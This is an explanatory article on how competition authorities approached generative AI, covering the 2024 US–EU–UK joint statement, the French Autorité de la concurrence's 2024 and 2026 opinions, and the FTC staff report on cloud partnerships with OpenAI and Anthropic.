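# Competition authorities on generative AI: the 2024 joint statement, the French opinion and the FTC report on AI partnerships

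## What did the US, EU and UK authorities jointly say about generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Between June 2024 and January 2025, competition authorities in Europe and the United States published three documents about who might come to control it. France's Autorité de la concurrence issued an opinion in June 2024. The heads of four US, EU and UK agencies signed a joint statement on 23 July 2024. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on the deals between large cloud companies and two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

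The joint statement is the most general of the three documents and has the least evidence behind it, but it is a good place to start because its concerns also appear in the other two.

### The supply chain and the law

An AI product depends on several stages of supply. Chipmakers design specialised chips for the enormous number of calculations AI requires. Cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, install those chips in data centres and rent out the processing power, or compute, over the internet. An AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or France's Mistral AI uses compute and very large collections of data to train a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Other companies build applications on top of the model, such as chatbots or tools that draft contracts.

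The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's guide *Competition guiding principles* describes these layers as interrelated, arguably more so than in any other sector. Some firms work at several layers at once, which economists call vertical integration. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and puts them into its own search engine. Integration can make products cheaper and better, but it also means a developer may have to rent compute from a company whose models compete with its own.

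Competition authorities enforce roughly three kinds of rules. They punish competitors who agree to fix prices or share out customers. They review mergers and can try to stop the harmful ones. They also act against firms that misuse market power, though being large is legal. Market power is the ability to keep prices high or terms poor without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. EU and French law call its misuse abuse of dominance, which covers both shutting out rivals and exploiting customers; the nearest US offence is monopolisation. To judge how much power a firm has, officials look at barriers to entry (what a newcomer would have to spend or overcome) and switching costs (what a customer would lose in money, time and technical work by changing supplier), which produce lock-in when they are high.

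In an enforcement case, officials bring evidence against a named firm, the firm defends itself, and the case can end in a fine or an order. Much of what these authorities publish involves no such accusation. In a market study, an authority gathers information about a whole sector and reports on how it works. The FTC's report came out of an inquiry of this type, in which companies were required to respond. An advisory opinion gives an authority's formal view on a competition question and is not binding. The French document is legally an opinion, but the G7 authorities' *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025) lists it among market studies, which fairly describes the work behind it. A joint statement carries the least weight of these because it only states what its signatories think and intend.

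### Three risks and three principles

Four officials signed: Margrethe Vestager, competition commissioner at the European Commission; Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); Jonathan Kanter, head of the antitrust division at the US Department of Justice; and Lina Khan, chair of the FTC. (The United States had two signatories because the Justice Department and the FTC share the enforcement of its competition law.)

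Their agencies had already been working on the subject. The Commission had called for contributions on generative AI and held a workshop in June 2024, and the CMA had published a paper on foundation models in April. IAI's *Fostering AI Innovation and Competition* (2024), a commentary from that autumn, describes the CMA paper as a significant shift from flexible guiding principles towards hinting that the CMA would use its powers. But the CMA, in its press release on the joint statement, calls the paper an update that set out six principles.

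In *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) first discuss the inputs that foundation models need, which are specialised chips, substantial compute, data at scale and expert staff. They say control over these inputs could let a small number of companies exploit bottlenecks. They describe no actual incident, but a hypothetical case illustrates the concern. A chipmaker with more orders than chips could first serve the customers who promise not to buy from its rivals. A competing chip designer could then have a better product and still find no buyers.

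Another risk is that large digital firms extend their existing market power. They already had strong positions when the AI boom began, and could use them to protect themselves from AI or to win in AI as well, especially where they control how products reach people. For example, a company that makes a phone's operating system could preinstall its own assistant and make all others harder to reach. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, who later held Kanter's job, worried that a dominant cloud provider might favour its own AI products, for instance by pricing them lower, giving them compute first or bundling them with its other services.

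The remaining risk is that major firms could use partnerships and investments to "undermine or coopt competitive threats". For example, a search company might buy a minority stake in a start-up whose chatbot could replace search, under a contract that gives the investor exclusive rights to the technology. Because this isn't a takeover, it may never trigger a merger review, but the start-up now has less reason to compete with its investor's main business. Vestager and her co-signatories accept that some of these arrangements may do no harm.

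Against these risks they set three principles.

- **Fair dealing** means that firms with market power should not use tactics that exclude others. A cloud provider that charged rival developers more for compute than it charged its own model team would offend against it.
- **Interoperability** means that products and inputs from different makers can work together. AI tools that run only on data stored in the same company's cloud cut against this. The signatories promise to look closely at any claim that interoperability would cost privacy or security, which is the usual defence of a closed system and is sometimes a sound one.
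- **Choice** means that businesses and consumers can pick among different products and leave the one they have. A contract that made it very expensive to move data to another cloud would be a plain example of lock-in. Under this heading the signatories also promise to check that investments and partnerships are not "sidestepping merger enforcement".

The joint statement is worded too loosely for a company's lawyer to tell from it whether a particular contract is legal. It says that its principles will "generally serve to enable competition" and that competition questions in AI "will be fact-specific".

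The joint statement also warns more briefly that algorithms could help competitors share sensitive information or fix prices, or let a firm discriminate unfairly between customers. Publishers, artists and other content creators could face monopsony, where only a few AI developers buy training material and can push down what they pay for it. On consumer protection, the statement commits only the CMA, the Justice Department and the FTC, the signatories with powers in that field. It mentions firms that use people's data deceptively to train models, firms whose training on business customers' data could expose commercial secrets, and the need to tell consumers when a product they buy or use contains AI.

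The joint statement does not change the law, create powers, define a market or accuse any company. The signatories stress that their legal powers differ and that their decisions "will always remain sovereign and independent". They offer each other a shared understanding of the issues, "as appropriate". In a note for journalists, the CMA added that signing the statement did not alter its merger review process for the AI partnerships it was then reviewing: Microsoft's with OpenAI and Inflection, and Amazon's with Anthropic.

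### The case for acting early, and the case against

The authorities argue for acting early. When a technology changes quickly, newcomers get a chance that they would not have in a settled market, but incumbents can close off that chance if they control the inputs or the route to customers. Feedback and network effects then make the incumbents' lead hard to reverse, because a product with more users earns more money and collects more data, which improves the product and draws in more users. An authority that waits for clear proof of harm may therefore win its case only after the market has tipped. Vestager and colleagues, "learning from our experience with digital markets", commit themselves to address risks before they become "entrenched or irreversible harms".

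They do not say which experience they mean, and they cite no data. Bologa describes the history that supporters of intervention have in mind. In their account, governments left the early internet alone, key markets became monopolies, and the same thing is now happening in AI. She also cites the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who argue that market power in AI would do a "double harm" by lowering wages for displaced workers while raising the price of AI.

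The objection to all this is that it rests on a forecast. The signatories admit to "many unknowns about the precise trajectory" of the technology. An official who steps in now has to guess which stage of supply will matter most and which firm will dominate it, and Bologa concedes that the race looks quite competitive at first glance. A wrong guess can leave start-ups short of money, because some may be able to pay for compute only through a partnership with a cloud company, and investors will put in less if they doubt that a large firm will be allowed to buy their stake. Such mistakes are also hard to notice afterwards, because the products that deterred investors would have funded are never made.

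Supporters of early action can reply that waiting also relies on a forecast that competition will sort the market out unaided. Both policies will sometimes be wrong, so it matters which errors are easier to correct. If an authority blocks a harmless deal, it can allow the next one, though the lost time cannot be recovered. But if it lets one firm come to dominate a market, breaking up that firm years later may not bring back the rivals that failed in the meantime. Early action can also be modest, such as a demand for documents or a challenge to one exclusivity clause.

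Much of the disagreement is about how strong feedback effects are in generative AI. If the leader accumulates users and their data, as happens in web search, delay is dangerous. If customers can switch models in an afternoon, the case for acting quickly is much weaker, at least for models, though chips and cloud may be different. The joint statement contains no evidence on this point. It seems enough to justify watching the market closely and investigating it, but not stopping any particular deal.

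### Do the present authorities still agree?

At least three of the four signatories have left their posts. Vestager's term ended in 2024, and Teresa Ribera took over the competition portfolio. Kanter and Khan left as the US administration changed around the start of 2025.

Turnover at the Justice Department has continued since. Slater lost her job as head of the antitrust division in February 2026. Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *Trump antitrust chief Gail Slater plans a comeback*, write that she had brought "a tough enforcement mindset" to the division. *MAGA’s Always Bogus “Antitrust Movement” Comes To A Screeching Halt* (2026), a Techdirt article openly hostile to the administration, attributes her dismissal to repeated clashes with senior officials. By July, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward had taken direct charge of the division without a formal announcement, according to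 Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Adam Candeub, the president's nominee to lead the division, had his Senate hearing on 5 August. Mallon (2026), in *Trump's antitrust pointman could reshape Big Tech cases against Google and Apple*, describes him as a leading critic of Big Tech.

Most of the 2024 concerns persist in Washington, although the people who signed the statement have left. In autumn 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow down development together. The administration's answer, as given in the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, resembled the 2024 signatories' warning that exclusionary tactics let powerful firms "deepen their moats". Bologa reports that US agencies are also looking into chip companies. This is stronger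 evidence that American officials still have similar concerns than that they still feel committed to a joint approach with Brussels and London.

The EU appears firmly committed to competition in AI, and its antitrust chief has a new argument for it. In September 2026 she or he argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior US official was more guarded, saying enforcers needed to hear more about proposed collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem.

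The British position is the hardest to interpret. On its page of the government website, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says its work has "a clear end goal – economic growth and household prosperity". This is compatible with the joint statement, which also said that open markets would bring growth. But an agency that treats growth as its end goal has more reason to listen when investors say that scrutiny will drive them away.

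### From the joint statement to the G7 summits

Cooperation has continued mainly through the G7, in which the EU also takes part. The agencies of all four signatories belong to its group of competition authorities, along with those of Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. In October 2024, under Italian chairmanship, the group adopted a Digital Competition Communiqué with what the Autorité de la concurrence describes as "a shared commitment to foster and protect competition in the AI sector". The participants discussed concentrated control of crucial inputs and barriers to entry, so within three months authorities from five more countries had taken up the joint statement's concerns. However, the communiqué is of little use as a guide to current American policy, because Khan and Kanter were still in office when it was adopted.

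The next summit, in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October 2025, took up pricing algorithms, which the joint statement had mentioned only in passing. Canada's Competition Bureau also opened a public consultation on these algorithms in 2025, and Italy's authority began to study their use in air fares, according to the *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets*. AI infrastructure came up again in December 2025 at a roundtable held by the OECD, which summarised it in its *Résumé de la table ronde sur la concurrence dans les infrastructures* (2026).

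On 4 December 2026 France hosted the G7 competition authorities in Paris. Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the subject as key inputs into AI, which headed the list of risks in July 2024. The topic was still on the agenda after two years and several changes of leadership, which suggests that officials consider it unresolved, although the summit does not commit any authority to bring a case.

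Two weeks earlier, in Bonn, the French authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, had said that the questions raised by digital markets cross borders and "call for ever closer cooperation". He gave the example of French and German work on Apple's App Tracking Transparency, which makes iPhone apps ask permission before they track a user (*10ème Journée franco-allemande de la concurrence*, Autorité de la concurrence, 2026). The French and German authorities apply the same EU competition rules and have worked in a common European network since 2004. American, British and EU officials have no such common law, and the joint statement was not meant to create one.

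## What did the French authority find in its study of generative AI?

The joint statement listed risks but offered no evidence for them. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 24-A-05 of 28 June 2024* (2024), published 25 days earlier, runs to more than 90 pages and is much better supported. The authority examined what a company needs to train a foundation model, who controls those things, and how the firms in control could keep others out.

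The Autorité de la concurrence opened the inquiry on its own initiative on 8 February 2024 and took written views until 22 March. About 40 parties and 10 associations gave their views, according to its press release, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024). In May it held a hearing with Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the telecoms company Orange, a government directorate for enterprise and France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors. The authority concentrated on the supply of models (their design, training and adaptation) and dealt only incidentally with consumers' use of them.

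A consultation like this is useful for learning where companies expect problems, but less useful for measuring those problems, since many respondents buy from or compete with the firms they describe. The authority thought it premature to define markets or decide which firms had market power.

### What a new developer needs

Developers' most pressing need in 2024 was for chips. Training a model means finding values for its several billion parameters, or weights, through calculations that run in parallel. Developers mostly use Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for this, though some large firms also design their own chips. GPUs are very expensive, and demand has exceeded supply since 2023. Nvidia's customers also depend on CUDA, its software for programming its chips and the only software fully compatible with them. This makes it harder for rival chipmakers to win customers, who may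 have to rework code they wrote for CUDA if they switch.

A few companies, such as Meta and Samsung, have data centres large enough for the work. Everyone else has to rent from a cloud provider. The same providers run marketplaces, known as Model-as-a-Service, through which business customers use AI models, so a developer may depend on a cloud company for both compute and sales.

Training data looked less scarce, since most of it came from public web pages or free archives such as Common Crawl, and developers gained an edge mainly by filtering it well. But respondents feared that public data would run short as models grew, which would make private collections more valuable. They were also unsure what the law allowed, as the New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles.

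Skills are a barrier because engineers can learn part of the job only by working on large models, which few employers have. The last barrier is money. Companies in the sector raised about $4 billion in 2022 and over $22 billion in 2023. These figures suggest that newcomers need huge sums, but also that investors were willing to provide them. It therefore matters who the investors are, and the authority observed that developers often need agreements with the large digital firms.

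### Why large digital firms start ahead

Google, Microsoft and Amazon can buy chips in bulk on preferential terms, and they design chips of their own. Google's parent company, Alphabet, can use YouTube as training data and pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for access to its content. Large firms can also offer salaries that few start-ups can match.

They gain from scale too. Training is mostly a fixed cost, so if training a model costs $100 million (an invented figure), that is $10 per user with ten million users and $1 with a hundred million. They also gain economies of scope, because one model can serve in a search engine, an office program and a phone. Users' reactions then help improve the next version. The scale advantage is smaller than for most software, however, because every answer uses compute, which adds to the cost.

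These firms can add generative AI to products people already use, so they have customers for it from the first day, while a start-up has to attract its own. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and office software, it reached people who had never looked for a chatbot.

### How the risks would harm competition

The authority did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Its opinion mostly described conduct that could be illegal if a powerful firm engaged in it.

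**Chip supply.** A chipmaker could raise prices, restrict supply, impose unfair terms or treat some buyers worse than others. A developer that gets too few chips, or gets them late, has to delay its model or make a less ambitious one. Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave add to the concern, because a supplier with a stake in one customer has a reason to serve that customer first. The press release says the authority "found" the main supply risks, but the opinion attributes them to France Digitale. Officials had already made a surprise inspection in the graphics card sector in September 2023.

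Cloud providers give start-ups credits, in effect free computing. The credits help a young company at first, but it is locked in if it has built its product around one provider's tools and cannot afford to move when they run out. Smaller cloud companies that cannot match the credits never get a chance to compete for the customer. The Autorité de la concurrence reported that practices of this kind, which it had identified in 2023, "appear to remain and even to be intensifying".

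A firm with an important data collection, such as an index of the web, could deny rival developers access to it. It could also sign exclusive deals with publishers or pay them sums that smaller developers cannot match. Several respondents said that large companies already used privacy and security rules as a pretext for denying others access to their users' data.

The Autorité de la concurrence's strongest example on data is its own Decision 24-D-03, which fined Google €250 million for breaking some of the commitments it had made in a dispute over payment for news. The authority found that Google had trained the model behind its chatbot, first called Bard and later Gemini, on content from press publishers and agencies without telling them or giving them an effective way to opt out. A publisher that relies on Google for readers can hardly respond by leaving its search engine. The fine also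 covered other breaches, so it isn't the penalty for AI training alone.

Hiring most of a start-up's staff can remove a competitor much as a takeover would, although the company hiring them acquires no shares. Microsoft, for example, hired most of Inflection's 70 staff. Respondents were not particularly worried about such hiring in 2024, and the authority asked only for vigilance.

**Tying and self-preferencing.** Tying means that a customer who wants one product has to take another with it. If a phone comes with an assistant installed, for instance, most users may adopt it without comparing it with rivals. Self-preferencing means that a company favors its own products. A company that runs a marketplace for models, for example, could list its own model first. Several respondents also objected to exclusive contracts between cloud providers and developers, which can limit a developer to one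 source of compute and one route to customers.

**Minority investments.** Besides weakening competition between the two companies, a stake may let the large firm learn the start-up's plans. The authority accepted that such investments also bring start-ups money and technology. Its complaint was that outsiders could not tell the harmful deals from the useful ones, because the companies disclosed so little. (The FTC later obtained the terms of the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships.)

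Hardly any respondents were concerned about collusion between AI companies.

### The ten proposals

Most of the proposals need no new legislation. Two rely on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms, called gatekeepers.

| Aim | Proposal | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| Make existing regulation work | 1. Assess whether Model-as-a-Service providers should become gatekeepers | European Commission |
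| | 2. Watch how cloud providers use credits in AI | DGCCRF, the French consumer protection and fraud directorate |
| | 3. Prevent the EU's AI Act from holding back small firms or serving large ones as a weapon | EU AI Office and the French authority in charge of the Act |
| Enforce competition law | 4. Stay vigilant and use every tool quickly if necessary | Authorities that enforce competition rules |
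| Widen access to compute | 5. Keep investing in supercomputers | Public funders at European level |
| | 6. Open public supercomputers to paying companies on equal terms, with priority for research | French government and the machines' operators |
| | 7. Set criteria of openness for models trained on them | No named body |
| Balance the data market | 8. Encourage rights holders to vary prices by use and to offer bundles | Public authorities, partly through a Culture Ministry advisory council |
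| | 9. Make more data available, especially in French | Public and private holders of data |
| Reveal investments | 10. Ask gatekeepers for more detail on minority stakes | European Commission |

The first proposal would probably change the most, because the DMA forbids certain practices in advance and the Commission would not have to prove an abuse each time. The tenth is narrower than it looks because it applies only to gatekeepers, and Nvidia was not one. The section on whether existing law is sufficient covers what the Commission has done about the DMA.

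### Are the barriers coming down?

The Autorité de la concurrence also gave reasons why the barriers might fall. Researchers can use public supercomputers free of charge if they publish their work, and a team at the university CentraleSupélec had trained a model called CroissantLLM on one of them. Better designs reduce the computation a model needs, and smaller models can run on a phone. Synthetic data, which an AI model generates, can replace some real data, though it may bring bias and more errors. The supercomputer example seems the weakest of these, because it does not show that a university can train a model that rivals the leading ones.

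Open models matter more. In the most common form, open-weight, a developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can run the model or adapt it to a particular task (fine-tuning). But the authority thought this "does little or nothing" for a firm that wants to train a rival model. The weights are the result of training, and to repeat that training a competitor would also need the code and data, and would still have to pay for the compute.

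That argument may go slightly too far. A developer can learn from a model's answers as well as from how it was made, for instance by using the answers as synthetic data. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, which suggests that the output is useful to competitors.

Two years later, Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on AI agents, provided newer evidence. An AI agent is software that can plan and carry out a task in several steps with some autonomy, rather than just answer a question. Companies can build agents on someone else's model, so the opinion contains a good deal about how easily they can get access to models.

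Open-weight models had become strong. In a comparison the authority consulted in July 2026, they scored lower than proprietary models overall, but the best came close to the leading proprietary models and often beat older versions of them. They were also more widely available. Of the main models on five cloud marketplaces in June 2026, four open-weight families (Llama 3, Mistral Small, gpt-oss and Qwen) were on all five, including those of the French providers Scaleway and OVH. Mistral Large was the only one of the main proprietary models on a French marketplace, Scaleway's. Google's Gemini 3 was available only from Google.

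So a company no longer needs to train a model to sell a good AI product. The Autorité de la concurrence found that the 2024 barriers to training persist, though it relied on respondents' answers rather than measured training costs. Its list of open models partly supports the earlier doubt, because many of them come from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, which could afford to train a model anyway. One exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released an open-weight reasoning model in January 2025 that came near the best of its time. A capable newcomer can still enter the market, but it has to secure enough computing power.

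On 17 December 2025 the authority also published a study of the competition questions raised by AI's energy use and environmental impact. Access to energy and how it is used are key factors in competition between AI service providers, according to *French competition authority's new thinking on how the relationship between artificial intelligence and energy could impact competition*, a Mondaq briefing on the study.

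Developers usually charge business users by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. In June 2026 a million tokens cost from a few US cents for the cheapest models to tens of dollars for the best, so a start-up could buy basic capability for very little. But agents use far more tokens than chatbots do, up to 1,000 times more for some tasks. One study that the authority cites put the cost of an answer at 4 cents in 2023 and the average cost of a complex task run by an agent at $1.20 in 2026. These are different products, so the comparison doesn't measure inflation in AI prices, but it helps to explain why Anthropic moved business subscribers to usage-based charges in April 2026.

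Running a successful model (inference) can cost far more in total than training it. This weakens the case that cheap access to models will spread power widely. A newcomer can avoid the cost of training by downloading an open model, but it then needs more compute as it gains customers, and will probably rent it from one of the large cloud companies. Even Anthropic has turned to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX for computing capacity.

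### The 2026 opinion on AI agents

The authority began this second inquiry on 8 January 2026, again on its own initiative. It received around 40 contributions, held hearings and spoke to other regulators. It also ran an experiment on shopping advice using ChatGPT and Gemini.

Staff generated 350 questions from imaginary shoppers about electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels, and checked them by hand. They added 200 follow-up questions asking for offers and prices for electronics and household appliances. Between 20 and 30 May, they put all 550 questions to both agents through their developer interfaces and recorded which websites the agents consulted.

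The two agents relied on different sources. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87% of the opening questions but almost never cited it, and it often searched in English when the question was in French. Gemini most often used YouTube, which Google owns, and the French retailer Cdiscount. A shop's chance of reaching a customer may therefore depend on which agent the customer uses. The authority warned that the results have no statistical significance and that the consumer apps may behave differently. The results also cannot establish that Google favours YouTube, since videos may simply be useful to someone choosing a television.

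The authority also reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than 84% of the sector worldwide in May 2026. It took this figure, which comes from the market research firm Sensor Tower, from an article on the French news site 01net. The article's headline was that ChatGPT had lost its majority for the first time, though OpenAI was still the largest of the three firms. The English summary, Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), uses "global market" where the French text has "sector", but the authority was not defining a market in the legal sense.

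The six recommendations again rely mainly on existing law:

- Public authorities should enforce the present rules fully and try guidelines before legislation. Any new rules should come from the EU.
- Competition authorities should watch large firms' stakes in rival agent developers, users' freedom to replace a default agent, and the criteria by which agents rank or recommend services.
- The Commission should continue its cloud investigations under the DMA and consider whether to regulate marketplaces for AI models.
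- Regulators and public services should help users to compare products, test agents themselves and coordinate their work.
- Companies should let competing agents work with their services, and let users take their data to another agent.
- Those who write the technical standards for shopping by AI agent should keep them open, so that no dominant firm controls them.

In 2024 the authority had asked nothing of the AI companies themselves. The request about portability, in particular, is aimed squarely at them.

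### Who holds power, in the authority's view

In 2024 the authority found that power came mainly from controlling inputs. Nvidia had the chips, the cloud companies had the data centres, and the authority treated OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as developers that depended on them. By 2026 it regarded access to users as the harder problem. Its English press release, *AI agents*, described barriers to expansion as higher than barriers to entry. Access to users becomes more valuable as models become more alike. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft can put Copilot into Word, and Meta can offer its assistant inside WhatsApp, which has three billion users.

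The authority acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic had won an important place without controlling the whole supply chain. But they might in time decide which shops, newspapers and travel sites a user sees, and the authority listed discrimination and paid influence over answers among the risks. This is mostly a prediction, since AI agents accounted for less than 5% of French shopping sites' traffic in 2026, although their share could approach 25% by 2030.

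The authority found different bottlenecks in 2026 than in 2024 partly because it had first studied how models are made and then studied how they are used. It still regards the earlier bottlenecks as real.

In its response to the 2026 consultation, ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to regulation, questioned the inquiry's framework, which is built around Big Tech, and its assumption that AI markets will develop as earlier digital platforms did. The authority's own findings partly support this criticism. Unlike users of a social network, people who use an agent don't benefit directly when others choose the same one, and many use several. Since March 2026 Anthropic has promoted a tool that lets users import the information another agent has stored about them, and Google has followed.

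Leaving an agent altogether is harder. A user may lose past conversations and saved projects, and a business may have to retrain staff, rebuild connections to its software or wait for a multi-year contract to end. The Autorité de la concurrence also noted that rival companies could block the import tools. Many customers can try a competitor fairly easily for now, but they will lose more by switching as an agent stores more information and handles more tasks.

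## What did the FTC find inside the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers?

The French authority complained that companies disclosed too little about their stakes in AI developers. The FTC could order companies to disclose more under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, and in January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The orders concerned three partnerships, the largest of their kind according to press reports: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic.

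The FTC asked for the contracts and the reasons behind them, evidence of the cloud companies' influence over their partners, internal analyses of the effect on competition, and anything the companies had told other governments. The companies sent material until September 2024. Staff of the agency's Office of Technology published their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), on 17 January, three days before the US administration changed.

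FTC staff had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out many names and figures. They usually wrote that "at least one" or "multiple" partnerships contained a particular contract term, and readers cannot tell whether "at least one" means exactly one. Staff made no finding on whether anyone had broken the law.

### Investments that come back as cloud sales

| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported cloud commitment |
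|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment made after Amazon's last $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

These figures come from press reports and company announcements. In each partnership, the developer agreed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which FTC staff called circular spending.

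Suppose an investor invests I in an AI developer, the developer spends C on the investor's cloud, and the cloud business keeps a share m of that revenue as profit. The investor's net outlay is I − mC. If I and C are both $4 billion, roughly the terms of Amazon's first deal with Anthropic, and the margin is 50%, the investor earns back $2 billion and holds a $4 billion stake for a net outlay of $2 billion.

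The 50% margin is an assumption, and Microsoft does not disclose its margin on sales to OpenAI, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. The calculation also leaves out how long the developer takes to spend the money (Anthropic had five years to spend its $4 billion), any later change in the value of the stake, and the risk that the developer fails. The biggest omission is the profit the cloud company could have earned without the deal. When chips are scarce, it could sell the same computing to another customer at a similar margin, so the deal brings in no extra cloud profit.

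At least one cloud company had claimed publicly that investments and cloud contracts were separate matters, negotiated by separate teams. FTC staff concluded from internal documents that multiple companies may see the two as linked. One cloud company listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership. Another document described the downside as limited, because the company could use or resell any data centre capacity its partner left unused.

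Financing a customer's purchases is not inherently improper. Carmakers, for example, lend their customers money to buy cars. But a smaller cloud company without billions to invest may be unable to compete for an AI developer's business, even if its computing is cheaper.

### What each side got

| Term | What it meant | Where staff found it |
|---|---|---|
| Equity or profit rights | The cloud company gains if the developer's value rises | All three partnerships |
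| Revenue sharing | One partner receives part of the other's sales | Multiple partnerships |
| Consultation | Cloud executives can advise the developer | At least one |
| Limits on dealing with others | The developer may not freely pass benefits to rival clouds | Multiple |
| Release parity | The developer's own service may not get ahead of the partner's cloud | At least one |
| Access to technology | The cloud company can use models or other intellectual property, in some cases commercially | Multiple |
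| Embedded engineers | Employees work mostly inside the partner company | At least one |
| Customer and revenue data | The cloud company sees figures from the developer's own sales | At least one |
| Use of model output | The cloud company can see the partner's output and plans to train its own models on it | At least one |
| Joint chip design | The developer tests and helps improve the cloud company's chips | Multiple cloud companies cited it |

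A developer can sell its model through a cloud company's marketplace or directly, through its own interface. Under a release parity term, it cannot sell a new model directly until the partner's cloud can offer it too, and it cannot keep a substantially better version for its own customers. It therefore loses one of the main ways to persuade customers to buy from it directly.

The cloud companies' formal control over the developers was looser. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board but gave it up in July 2024. One person had served on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. FTC staff noted that some cloud companies used their rights of influence more than others.

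Microsoft's position depended more on its rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

In return, the developers got discounts on computing. Some were much larger than certain advertised discounts, though FTC staff did not know how they compared with other privately negotiated prices. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. The developers also got help from the cloud companies' engineers and access to those companies' business customers. One company in the study believed that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that a cloud partnership was an important way to get enough computing power to do so.

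### The three areas to watch

In Section 5, staff turned from the contracts to their possible effects.

The FTC first considered access to computing and talent. A cloud company that owns part of a developer has a reason to serve that developer before competing developers, just as Nvidia has a reason to favor CoreWeave, in which it owns a stake. The contracts could also hurt rival clouds, which need large customers to expand. One cloud company wrote internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers", whose steep discounts encouraged "hoarding behavior". In 2023 a cloud company admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity.

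A shortage of chips explains much of this. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that nearly everyone had too little AI capacity to meet demand, mainly because chips were scarce, and any seller with too little stock will favour customers who sign long contracts. The hoarding memo described hoarding as a problem, which hardly suggests a plan to harm rivals. FTC staff reported less about talent. One company described its "talent bar" as "exceptionally high", which would be true in any young field, and staff left open whether the partnerships would concentrate skilled people in fewer firms.

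The second concern was switching costs. Spending commitments, exclusivity and the technical work of switching can all keep a developer with one cloud company. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and its public code shows that the move was still under way 17 months later. Amazon's and Google's own chips are available only through their clouds, so a developer that builds around them would have to change both chip and cloud to leave. The report's evidence on switching costs comes mostly from contracts and public records. Its most telling internal document appears in an earlier section and lists the kinds of parity a cloud company had sought, in release dates, features, prices, sales commissions and marketing. But a long commitment also lets a cloud company build data centres without fear that they will stand empty, and the customer usually gets a lower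 price. Anthropic had two cloud partners during the study, so it was not locked into one.

The FTC's evidence is strongest on sensitive information. All three cloud companies develop models that may compete with their partners'. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". According to another document, waiting for the company's own models to mature was risky, and working with the partner meant it could "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining models. One company described a risk that cloud companies would be "cloning" their partners' research.

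Investors normally see a company's accounts, and a cloud provider has to know what its largest customer will need before building for it. Engineers who design a chip together must also share technical details. These reasons do not explain as well why a cloud company would train its own models on its partner's output. The developer may have agreed to that for a good price, but the redactions make it impossible to tell.

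### The dispute over the report

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships "can create lock-in", keep start-ups from getting what they need to build AI, and expose sensitive information. FTC staff were more careful, writing "could" and "might" throughout, and said that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work.

Two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from Section 5. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he also thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to Big Tech's dominance, and he wanted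 the FTC to stop incumbents from controlling AI developers to weaken that challenge. The competition authorities had given much the same warning about partnerships in their joint statement.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared Ferguson's objection to Section 5. She valued the more detailed account of the deals and said it left "no doubt" that the three cloud companies had significant roles in shaping AI. She also suggested that the FTC might examine whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech, which staff had not studied. Ferguson soon succeeded Khan as chair, so these statements may be a better indication of later US policy than Khan's. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025), in *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, also treats them and the report as a guide to future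 enforcement.

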